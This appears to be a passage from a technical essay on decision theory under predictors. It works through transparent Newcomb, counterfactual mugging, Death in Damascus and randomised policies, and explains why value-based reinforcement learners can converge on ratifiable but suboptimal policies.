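In the original problem, the predictor puts the million in the box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box. If the box is transparent, this rule doesn't determine what a perfect predictor does for some policies. Consider an agent that takes one box if the million is missing and both boxes if it is there. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes one. Every forecast about this agent is wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot follow the rule. For an agent that takes both boxes if the million is missing and one box if it is there,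 either forecast would come true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

To remove the difficulty, the rule must specify what the agent sees in the situation the predictor considers. Drescher's predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. In the version worked out here, the predictor instead leaves the box empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The agent may see a full or an empty box, and in either case can take one box or both, so there are four policies.

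| On seeing an empty box | On seeing a full box | What happens | Payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Box is full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| One box | Both boxes | Box is full, agent takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | Box is empty, agent takes both | $1,000 | 1 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Box is empty, agent takes both | $1,000 | 1 |

Each policy leads to a single outcome with probability 1, so its expected payoff is the payoff of that outcome. The optimal policy is to take the box alone when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. This pays $1,001,000, which no agent can get from a perfect predictor when the box is opaque. The losses range from 0 for a payoff of $1,001,000 to 1 for a payoff of $1,000. A payoff of $0 doesn't need a loss, because an agent that would take an empty box alone never finds it empty.

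Another common mistake in this problem is to leave out policies that differ only on observations that never occur. Under the optimal policy, the agent always sees a full box and takes both boxes. Someone who describes policies by what the agent ends up doing might call this policy "take both boxes", but that also describes the last policy in the table, which pays $1,000. The two policies differ only in what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, which never happens under the optimal policy. The box is full because the agent would leave $1,000 behind in that situation, and the agent loses no money by being willing to do so.

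Soares and Fallenstein give a case with the same feature that looks more like ordinary blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a trading agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent would pay. A policy of paying costs the agent $100 million. Refusing would cost more than paying if the virus were released, but a policy of refusing costs nothing because the researcher never releases it.

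### Why solving backwards fails

Working backwards from the last decision, as an agent can in an ordinary environment, would avoid listing whole policies. With 13 decision points and two actions at each, the agent would compare two actions at each point that can arise instead of comparing 8,192 policies.

In counterfactual mugging, the only decision comes after heads. Paying then gives −$100 and refusing gives $0, so the backward method selects refusing. This policy averages $0, whereas a policy of paying averages $4,950.

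The method goes wrong because it treats the tails branch as settled while it chooses the action for heads. The action for heads determines whether the agent receives $10,000 or nothing after tails. Switching from refusing to paying changes the average payoff by

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the backward method counts only the $100.

A symmetric variant shows that the method's failure here is not due solely to including a branch that did not happen in the average. Omega tosses the coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way.

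| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that works backwards compares paying with refusing after heads, while holding its behaviour on tails fixed. Refusing saves it $100, whatever it would do on tails. The same reasoning applies after tails, so the agent refuses on both and leaves with nothing however the coin lands. An agent that pays on both leaves with $9,900 either way.

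In the other two problems, the action also changes the chance of reaching the decision. With the transparent box, the backward method starts from an empty box and selects taking both, since $1,000 is better than nothing. This choice makes the predictor leave the box empty. In XOR blackmail, the method starts from the letter, after which ν gives −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so it repeats the conditioning mistake and selects paying. Holding the state of the house fixed and counting only what each action causes would correctly favour refusing. But this change does not fix the backward method in general, because holding the coin fixed in the same way still wrongly favours refusing Omega.

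The subgame perfect equilibrium, a standard solution concept in game theory, relies on backward reasoning. According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), it assumes that decisions are counterfactually independent of the past, meaning that the past would have been the same if the agent had decided differently. The paper calls this the "two-boxer" assumption. It fails when a predictor has already responded to the agent's policy.

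Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer choosing a whole policy over choosing each action after the observation. The two methods often agree, but when they differ, policy selection does better, because an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that waits for its observations, while the reverse is not true. The actions that an agent would choose one by one after each possible observation together make up a policy. That policy is already on the list of enumerated policies, so its expected loss cannot be lower than the list's minimum.

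*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) shows that an agent that follows EDT may pay to avoid an observation. In its Optional Newcomb problem, the box is opaque, but experimenters will reveal its contents before the choice unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has put the million in the box if it forecast that the agent would end up taking only that box. Once the agent knows the contents, it will take both boxes, whether the million is there or not, so it expects to find the box empty if it looks. If it doesn't look, it will take one box and very probably find the million, so it pays the dollar.

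With a perfect predictor, this agent leaves with $999,999. A policy of keeping the dollar and taking one box whatever the experimenters reveal yields $1,000,000. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that the agent would like to commit its later self to that policy but has no way to do so. An agent that follows the optimal policy gets the $1,000,000 without needing a way to commit its later self.

### When solving backwards is safe

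The backward method works if each action affects only what comes after it. The expected loss of a policy is a sum over outcomes, only some of which pass through a given decision point. Suppose the action at that point changes neither the probability of reaching it nor anything on the other branches. Then only the expected loss from that point on varies with the action, so an action that minimizes this loss also minimizes the total.

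Ordinary environments meet this condition at every decision point, and some decision points may meet it even in a problem with a predictor. In the transparent problem, the predictor ignores what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the box is full, taking both adds $1,000 whatever the rest of the policy is, so the agent can settle that action first. This leaves two policies to compare. Taking one box on seeing an empty box pays $1,001,000, and taking both pays $1,000. Likewise, the predictor in the lamp problem considers only the agent's action on red, so the agent can settle on taking both boxes on green and then compare two policies instead of four.

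At the remaining points, starting with any policy and improving one action at a time can stop short of the optimum, even if the agent counts each change's full effect on the expected loss, including the predictor's response. This method works in counterfactual mugging, where switching from refusing to paying gains $4,950. But suppose the predictor in the lamp problem fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box on both colours. An agent that takes both boxes on both colours gets $1,000. If it switches to one box on red alone, the opaque box stays empty, and the agent gets $0 on red and $1,000 on green, for an average of $500. Switching on green alone gives the same average. Since neither change is an improvement, the method stops at $1,000, although changing both actions together would bring $1,000,000. To be sure of finding the optimum, the agent has to compare all combinations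 of actions at the points that the predictor considers, which here means all four policies.

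## Predictors that err and agents that randomise

The calculations so far assumed that the predictor never errs and that each policy fixes a single action at every point. If the predictor sometimes errs, only the probabilities in ν change, and the agent can still list its policies and compare them. If the agent may also randomise, it has infinitely many policies to compare, so it needs algebra or calculus to find the best one, and sometimes no best policy exists.

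### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the opaque box may hold a prize M, the other box holds a sure sum k, and the predictor forecasts either policy correctly with probability r. An agent that takes one box receives M with probability r and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes both receives k with probability r and M + k otherwise. The average payoffs are

- one box: rM
- both boxes: k + (1 − r)M.

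One-boxing has the higher average when rM > k + (1 − r)M, which rearranges to

r > 1/2 + k/(2M).

For the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000, the right-hand side is 0.5005, the figure that Gardner's correspondents found.

According to *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), writers on the problem generally agree that the predictor's accuracy doesn't matter as long as it is slightly better than chance. This is true of the usual sums because the $1,000,000 prize is a thousand times the sure sum. If the sure sum is raised to $500,000, one-boxing is better only when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.75. If it is $1,000,000 or more, one-boxing is not better even with a perfect predictor.

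Errors make all four payoffs possible, so the losses now run from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for $0. With the usual sums, the expected loss is 1 − 1000r/1001 for one-boxing and 1000r/1001 for two-boxing. Both equal 1/2 at the threshold, and the optimal loss is lower at every other r. If the predictor always errs, for example, it fills the box for every two-boxer, so two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and a loss of 0.

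The derivation assumes that the predictor is equally good at forecasting both policies. If it isn't, one-boxing is better when f₁ − f₂ > k/M, where f₁ is the chance of a full box under one-boxing and f₂ is the chance under two-boxing. Consider a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for nearly everyone, and so is right about 99% of one-boxers but only 2% of two-boxers. The box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 98% of two-boxers. One-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $981,000, so one-boxing is still optimal. Yet in a population where nine people in ten take both boxes, this predictor would be right less than 12% of the time. An agent therefore can't work out which policy is better from the predictor's overall success rate, and needs to know f₁ − f₂ instead.

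The threshold formula also applies to counterfactual mugging, where an agent that would pay $100 on heads receives $10,000 on tails. If Omega predicts the policy correctly with probability r, a policy of paying averages 5,000r − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing averages 5,000(1 − r) dollars. Paying is better when r exceeds 0.505, which is 1/2 + k/(2M) with k = $100 and M = $10,000. The coin halves both the expected payment and the expected prize, so it doesn't change the threshold.

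XOR blackmail, the case of the homeowner and the termite letter, has no such threshold. Suppose the predictor is right about the termites but forecasts the homeowner's policy correctly only with probability r. A homeowner whose policy is to pay then receives the letter with probability r if her house is sound and 1 − r if it has termites. With a 1% chance of termites and r = 0.9, she pays the $1,000 in 89.2% of cases, so her policy costs an average of $892 more than refusing, compared with $990 when the predictor is perfect. Paying doesn't protect her house at any level of accuracy, so refusing remains optimal.

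### Policies that fix probabilities

The definition of a Newcombian problem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* covers only deterministic policies. To allow randomising, let π(a | h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after a history h of actions and observations. With the actions added to the inputs of ν, the probability of a complete outcome becomes

P(a₀o₀a₁o₁… | π) = π(a₀) × ν(o₀ | π, a₀) × π(a₁ | a₀o₀) × ν(o₁ | π, a₀o₀a₁) × …

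and so on up to the last observation. A deterministic policy is one in which every π(a | h) is 0 or 1. All the old policies therefore remain available, and allowing the agent to randomise can't make the best achievable result worse.

Whether it makes the result better depends on how the predictor responds. Take a problem with one choice between two actions, and let p be the probability of the first. Write u₁(p) and u₂(p) for the average payoffs of the two actions when the predictor responds to p. The policy's average payoff is

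V(p) = p × u₁(p) + (1 − p) × u₂(p).

In an ordinary environment, u₁ and u₂ are constants, so V is a straight line in p. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A predictor can make u₁ and u₂ vary with p, and V may then be a curve with its highest point between the ends.

In Newcomb's problem the usual assumptions keep V straight. Aryal and colleagues put 10 units in the opaque box when the forecast is one-boxing, and always put 1 unit in the other. Their predictor reads p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, and forecasts one-boxing with probability

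F(p) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where α is the predictor's accuracy. If the agent is certain to take one box, F is α, and if it is certain to take both, F is 1 − α. The average payoff is

V(p) = 10F(p) + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The multiplier of p is positive when α > 0.55, so the best policy is always to take one box. It is negative when α < 0.55, so the best policy is always to take both. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives an average payoff of 5.5, so every policy is optimal. The threshold formula also gives 0.55 when M = 10 and k = 1.

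Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that carries out this comparison. The agent calculates the expected reward of each policy in a finite list, selects the best and draws an action from it. The program passes both the policy and the action to the simulated environment, which uses the policy to generate the predictor's response. Across the range of predictor accuracies, the agent selected the optimal policy, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the calculated optimum.

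This tests optimisation but not learning. The programmers gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent doesn't revise its model after any of the 1,000 episodes. The worst-case reasoning that distinguishes infra-Bayesian agents from others also has no effect, because an agent that knows its environment exactly has only one hypothesis to evaluate. Any program that maximised V(p) from the same inputs would get the same results.

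They claim in their abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents". For Newcomb's problem, they base this on an argument about what CDT would recommend, and they acknowledge that EDT also recommends taking one box when the predictor is accurate enough. The experiment does confirm that an agent can represent, in working code, how a predictor responds to its policy and choose accordingly. They say the same approach also reaches the optimum in several problems where the agent may have to randomise, including Death in Damascus.

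### Death in Damascus

The Death in Damascus problem comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be.

Bell and colleagues give the man a reward of 10 if he avoids Death and 0 if he doesn't. Death responds to the man's policy, going to Damascus with the same probability d with which the man stays there. The two draws are independent. The man survives if he stays and Death goes to Aleppo, which has probability d(1 − d), or if he flees and Death goes to Damascus, which has the same probability. His expected reward is

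10d(1 − d) + 10(1 − d)d = 20d(1 − d).

This is 0 at d = 0 and d = 1, because a man who is certain to go to one city finds Death waiting there. It is highest at d = 1/2, where it equals 5, so the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin. With losses of 0 for survival and 1 for death, the optimal loss is 1/2, while both deterministic policies have a loss of 1. Randomising is also optimal in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent knows the player's policy, since the opponent can exploit any move that the player favours.

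In this problem, a less accurate predictor makes randomising less valuable without changing the optimal policy. Suppose Death forecasts a deterministic policy correctly with probability α, and responds to randomised policies through the same formula F as in Newcomb's problem. The expected reward becomes

10(1 − α) + 20(2α − 1)d(1 − d).

For any α above 1/2, this is highest at d = 1/2, where it is still 5. Always going to the same city earns 10(1 − α). If Death is right 90% of the time, a man who always stays earns 1, and one who tosses a coin earns 5. If Death is right 55% of the time, the man who always stays earns 4.5.

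The best probability is not always 1/2. In Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo brings a reward of 5, as if a man who meets Death there escapes half the time. Let a be the probability of going to Aleppo, which is also the probability that Death goes there. Going to Aleppo earns 5a + 10(1 − a), or 10 − 5a, on average, and staying in Damascus earns 10a. The policy's expected reward is

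a(10 − 5a) + (1 − a)10a = 20a − 15a².

The slope of this curve is 20 − 30a, which is zero at a = 2/3. The optimal policy is therefore to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and stay in Damascus with probability 1/3.

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always stay in Damascus | 0 |
| Always go to Aleppo | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 6.25 |
| Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 |

The man favours Aleppo because meeting Death there is less bad, but raising a also makes Death more likely to go there. At a = 2/3, both cities offer an average of 6.67, so the policy is also ratifiable, meaning that the man has no reason to depart from it once he expects to follow it.

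A program that compares a finite list of policies may slightly miss this optimum. If the list contains only multiples of 0.1, the best entry is a = 0.7, which earns 6.65. The shortfall is small because the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

A predictor that responds to probabilities can also make randomising harmful. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which both players receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The other player draws an action from the agent's policy. If the agent chooses a with probability p, its expected reward is 2p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest, at 2/3, when p = 1/3 and highest, at 2, when p = 1. The agent does best by always choosing a, because any randomising creates a risk that the players' choices differ.

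### Whether the predictor can foresee the coin toss

In these calculations, the predictor knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A predictor might instead forecast the action itself, however the agent arrives at it. Leslie (1991) describes someone who has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible. A message in the opaque box has correctly named the choice every time.

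If Death can foresee the result of the coin toss, the man dies under every policy, so every policy has a loss of 1 and randomising gains him nothing. If Death instead foresees the result with probability s and otherwise knows only the policy, the expected reward is (1 − s) × 20d(1 − d). Tossing a fair coin is best whenever s is below 1, though its expected reward falls from 5 to 5(1 − s).

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that randomises gets the same average payoff whether the predictor foresees the result or makes an independent draw from the agent's policy. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between one box and both. A predictor that foresees the result gives it $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half. A predictor that draws independently gives it $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 a quarter of the time each. The average is $500,500 either way. The agent's payoff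 is the prize, if there is one, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes, so its average depends on how often the box is full and how often the agent takes both, but not on how often the two coincide. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, survival depends entirely on whether the agent and Death choose the same city.

This also affects what "accuracy" means. In the formula of Aryal and colleagues, a predictor with α = 1 forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, the forecast matches the action only half the time. Someone who compared the forecasts with the actions would conclude that the predictor was guessing, even though it had read the policy correctly. An accuracy figure estimated from agents that don't randomise therefore doesn't apply to individual choices by an agent that does.

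Bell and colleagues consider a predictor of policies more realistic than a predictor of actions for AI systems. Such a system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code can work out the probabilities with which it chooses. This argument holds only if the predictor lacks the starting value used to generate the pseudo-random numbers, because with that value and the code it could calculate the action itself.

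Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will consciously randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. Under this rule, an agent that takes one box with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 averages 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is less than the $1,000 from always taking both boxes or the $1,000,000 from always taking one. No randomised policy can therefore be optimal, and the agent only has to compare always taking one box with always taking both.

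The stipulation helps the philosophical argument by preventing the agent from making itself unpredictable, but it requires a remarkably powerful predictor. If Nozick's rule covers every randomised policy, an agent that takes one box with probability 0.999999 finds the box empty and averages a tenth of a cent, while an agent that is certain to take one box gets $1,000,000. If a predictor ran a copy of the first agent a thousand times, there is about a 99.9% chance that the copy would take one box every time, and the predictor could not then tell the two agents apart. The word "consciously" may exempt an agent that takes both boxes by accident, but the predictor then needs to know why an agent sometimes takes both boxes as well as how often.

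In Nozick's other example of randomising, an agent takes one action if the next object it sees is blue and the other if it isn't. Formally, this is a deterministic policy that responds to an observation, like a policy in the lamp problem. It is random only to a predictor that can't foresee the colour. To turn the story into a Newcombian problem, we have to decide whether the colour is an observation in O or part of the agent's randomising, and what the predictor knows about it.

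### A twin who is less decisive

In Newcomb's problem and in Death in Damascus, the predictor's probabilities are linear in the agent's. Cooper and colleagues give an example of a nonlinear response, the prisoner's dilemma with a less decisive twin. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate, by staying silent, or defect, by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming new memories and wakes twice, facing the decision each time. She counts as defecting if she defects on either occasion. Dorothea's utilities are as follows.

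| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea gains 2 by defecting whichever column applies. But the twins reason alike, so Dorothea takes her own policy as evidence about Theodora's. If she cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

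F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The formula looks arbitrary, but Cooper and colleagues show that a simple procedure would produce it. Suppose Theodora simulates Dorothea three times and notes which action Dorothea takes in the majority of runs. She then takes that action with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6. The chance that at least two of three runs show cooperation is 3p² − 2p³. Putting this into the procedure gives

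F(p) = 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³),

which multiplies out to the formula above. Theodora is less decisive than her sister because she goes against the majority one time in six even when Dorothea is certain.

Theodora repeats the procedure independently on each awakening, so she cooperates both times with probability F(p)². Dorothea's expected utility is

p × 3F(p)² + (1 − p) × [5F(p)² + 2(1 − F(p)²)] = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

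The term 2(1 − p) is her gain from defecting, and 3F(p)² is her gain from Theodora's cooperation. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second.

| p | F(p) | F(p)² | Dorothea's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 2.083 |
| 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.132 | 1.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.653 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 2.083 |

Both deterministic policies have an expected utility of exactly 25/12, or about 2.083. To find the optimum, we set the slope of the expected utility to zero. The slope of F is 4p(1 − p), so the condition is

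−2 + 24p(1 − p)F(p) = 0, or p(1 − p)F(p) = 1/12.

This has two solutions between 0 and 1. The one near p = 0.36 is the worst policy, and the one near p = 0.883 is the best, with an expected utility of about 2.193. Dorothea should defect about one time in eight and cooperate otherwise.

Occasional defection benefits Dorothea because Theodora's response hardly changes near p = 1. If Dorothea cooperates 99% of the time instead of always, she gains 0.02 from her own defections. The majority of three runs is still almost certain to be cooperation, so she loses only about 0.001 from the fall in Theodora's cooperation. As p falls further, majorities for defection become more common, and below 0.883 each further reduction makes her lose more than she gains.

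The table also shows that searching for the optimum by small steps can fail. If Dorothea starts from certain defection (p = 0), raising p lowers her expected utility until p reaches about 0.36. A search that accepted only small improvements would therefore stay at p = 0. Similarly, an agent with a deterministic policy can miss a better combination of actions if it changes only one action at a time.

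Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the story in which randomising has no advantage. Dorothea now takes medication that confuses her with probability 0.2, in which case she chooses at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with the same probability. Dorothea's expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, which rises with p, so her best policy is to intend to cooperate every time. This gives her 2.9, although the medication still makes her defect one time in ten.

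### When an optimal policy exists

When the agent may randomise, an optimal policy still exists if the predictor's response is continuous, meaning that the probabilities of the predictor's response change as little as we like when the policy's probabilities change by a small enough amount. With a finite horizon, the expected loss is a finite sum of products of the policy's probabilities and those in ν, so it is continuous whenever ν is. The set of policies is closed and bounded, so the expected loss reaches its minimum there.

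If the predictor's response jumps, the problem may have no optimal policy. An example is the predictor that fills the opaque box if and only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is greater than 1/2. As that probability falls towards 1/2, the average payoff approaches $1,000,500 but never reaches it. A program that compares a finite list of policies would still return an answer, such as 0.51 if the list goes in steps of 0.01, but it would return a different answer with a finer list.

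The lack of an optimal policy does little practical harm here, since the agent can get as close to $1,000,500 as it likes. With p = 1/2 + e, for a small positive e, it falls short by 1,000e dollars. Strictly speaking, there is no longer an optimal loss, only a bound that the agent can approach.

A predictor that estimates p by running the agent can't reproduce the jump exactly. Suppose it runs the agent an odd number of times and fills the box if the agent one-boxes in most of the runs. Let Q(p) be the probability that it fills the box. The agent averages 1,000,000Q(p) + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is continuous in p, so an optimal policy exists for any number of runs.

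| Runs | Optimal probability of one-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 101 | 0.703 | about $1,000,287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | about $1,000,426 |

With more runs, the agent can take both boxes more often and still be nearly certain to one-box in most of them. The optimal probability moves towards 1/2 and the average payoff towards $1,000,500. But the limiting policy, p = 1/2, is a bad one under the exact rule that the repeated runs approximate.

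Cooper and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the response is continuous. If continuous approximations converge uniformly to the true response, meaning that the largest error over all policies shrinks to zero, then the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach optimal policies of the true one. They also show that sampling can produce such approximations for any continuous response. An agent whose model of a continuous predictor is accurate enough across all policies will therefore choose a policy close to an optimal one.

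Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but one can also exist without it. Under Nozick's rule about randomising, the payoff jumps from almost nothing to $1,000,000 at p = 1, yet one-boxing with certainty is still the unique optimal policy because the payoff is high at p = 1 itself. Under the "greater than 1/2" rule, the payoff is high just above p = 1/2 but not at 1/2. Cooper and colleagues also use a problem with a unique optimal policy to prove that, when responses may be discontinuous, no theory in a broad class of theories of how to form beliefs about one's own location can always make CDT agree with the optimum.

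## Learning from rewards, and why it can miss the optimal policy

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows ν, including how the predictor responds to policies the agent has never followed. An agent without this knowledge can try to learn from experience which actions bring high rewards. Standard learning methods find an optimal policy in an ordinary environment if they explore enough, but with a predictor they may settle on a worse policy or never settle. Bell and colleagues worked out much of the theory for value-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the reward from each action and favours the actions with the highest estimates.

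### How a value-based learner works

Take a problem with one choice per episode. The learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a. After taking a and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

new Q(a) = (1 − η) × old Q(a) + η × r.

The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q(a) is the plain average of the rewards that action has brought. In problems with several steps, the learner keeps an estimate for each action in each state and adds the estimated value of the next state to r.

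A second rule turns the estimates into a policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise explores by picking another action at random. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. When τ is high, the learner chooses almost uniformly, and when τ is low, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually let ε or τ fall towards zero, so the learner explores less as its estimates improve.

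In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy of one-boxing with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so always taking one box is optimal. But the learner estimates the reward for each action, not for each policy.

| p | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
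| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every p, so the learner shifts towards it. As p falls, the box is full less often and the average reward from each choice drops. A learner that keeps exploring and converges therefore ends up always taking both boxes. It earns 5, although always taking one box would have earned 10.

The learner's data are accurate, but they don't show how a policy would perform once others expected it. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose a test car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The test may well favour careful driving, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once a whole fleet is known to be careful, other drivers may start cutting its cars off, which would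 make journeys much longer and remove some of the safety benefit. The test couldn't detect this because it varied the driving style without varying what other drivers expected.

Whether the learner fails in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor foresees each action instead of responding to p, the box is full exactly when the learner takes one box. The estimates then approach 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so the same learner learns to one-box.

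### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward of all available actions. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same expected reward, even if an action it never takes has a higher one.

The term comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. Roughly, ratificationists count a decision as rational only if, assuming the agent has already made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the acts it leads to. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability.

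Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner visits infinitely often. They assume that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning its probability of taking an action with the highest estimate approaches 1, and that its estimates approach the true expected rewards under the policy it converges to. Suppose the limiting policy sometimes took an action worse than another available one. The better action would eventually have the higher estimate, so the learner's probability of taking the worse one would approach zero, contradicting the assumption that the limiting policy sometimes takes it.

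The assumption about estimates holds for the usual update rules if the predictor's response is continuous, the learning rates are suitable and the learner tries every action infinitely often. If the learner stops trying some actions, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the limit is weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable. A learner that starts out one-boxing and stops exploring before it has tried both boxes can therefore keep earning 10, but only by luck. In an ordinary environment, stopping exploration that early could leave it stuck with a poor action.

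Ratifiability is a poor guide to a policy's quality. In the coordination game from the previous section, where the other player draws an action from the agent's own policy, three policies are strongly ratifiable. Always choosing a earns 2, always choosing b earns 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 on average, the lowest of any policy. In Death in Damascus, however, the only strongly ratifiable policy is the optimal one, a fair coin toss.

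Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the probability of the first. The expected rewards are

- first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²
- second action: −100(p − 1/2)².

The policy's average reward is p − 100(p − 1/2)². It peaks at 0.5025 when p = 101/200, where its slope, 1 − 200(p − 1/2), is zero. The first action earns exactly 1 more than the second at every p, so no policy that mixes them is ratifiable in either sense. A learner that keeps exploring can converge only to p = 1, which earns −24. One that stops exploring might also converge to p = 0, which earns −25. Converging loses far more reward here than in Newcomb's problem.

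### Learners that never settle

Every problem with a continuous response has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, that policy is a fair coin toss. An ε-greedy learner can't converge to it because it always strongly favours whichever city has the higher estimated reward. The learner may still visit each city in half of all episodes by switching its preference back and forth, but it earns less than a coin toss would because Death responds to its current policy. With ε = 0.01, it earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 per episode, whichever city it currently favours, compared with 5 for the coin toss.

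Bell and colleagues also study the long-run frequencies of actions when the policy doesn't converge. For learners that are nearly deterministic at each moment in a one-state problem, they prove that all actions with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when always taken. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, always staying earns 0 and always going to Aleppo earns 5, so the two actions can't both have positive long-run frequencies. Their other conditions rule out convergence to staying in Damascus if the learner keeps exploring and does so evenly. So if the frequencies converge, the learner goes to Aleppo almost every time and earns about 5, compared with 6.67 for the optimal mixture.

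A softmax learner can do better, because it can mix when its estimates are close. It goes to Aleppo with the optimal probability of 2/3 when its estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus by τ × ln 2. As the temperature τ falls, this difference has to shrink with it, and random errors in the estimates must be smaller still. Bell and colleagues set the temperature after n episodes to n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations at each of a range of cooling rates, and 510,000 at each of the more closely spaced rates between c = 0.5 and c = 0.55. They counted a run as converged if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 episodes.

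The learner reliably reached the optimal mixture when cooling was slow enough. The curve of success against cooling rate has a kink at c = 0.5, which kept appearing in repeats of the experiment. At that setting, the temperature falls at about the same rate as the error in an average of n rewards, n^(−1/2), so faster cooling may let random errors determine which city the learner prefers. The simulations support cooling slowly in practice, but 5,000 episodes can't establish what happens in the limit.

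Slow cooling is not always enough. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, there are three actions with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. The expected reward of action i is

xᵢ₊₁ + 8,788 × xᵢ × B,

where action 1 follows action 3. B is the product of the three numbers xⱼ − 1/4 if all the probabilities are at least 1/4, and 0 otherwise. Choosing uniformly is both the only strongly ratifiable policy and the optimal one, with an average reward of about 2.03. No policy averages more than 1/3 when B is zero.

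Suppose the learner is slightly off the optimum, with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The three actions then earn about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The first action looks best because the learner already takes it slightly more often, so the learner starts taking it even more often and moves away from the optimum. Bell and colleagues prove that if a softmax learner's temperature falls to zero, it tries every action infinitely often, and it uses the same learning rate for all of them, then with probability 1 it fails to converge. The proof also requires some randomness in the rewards, so that two estimates are never exactly equal.

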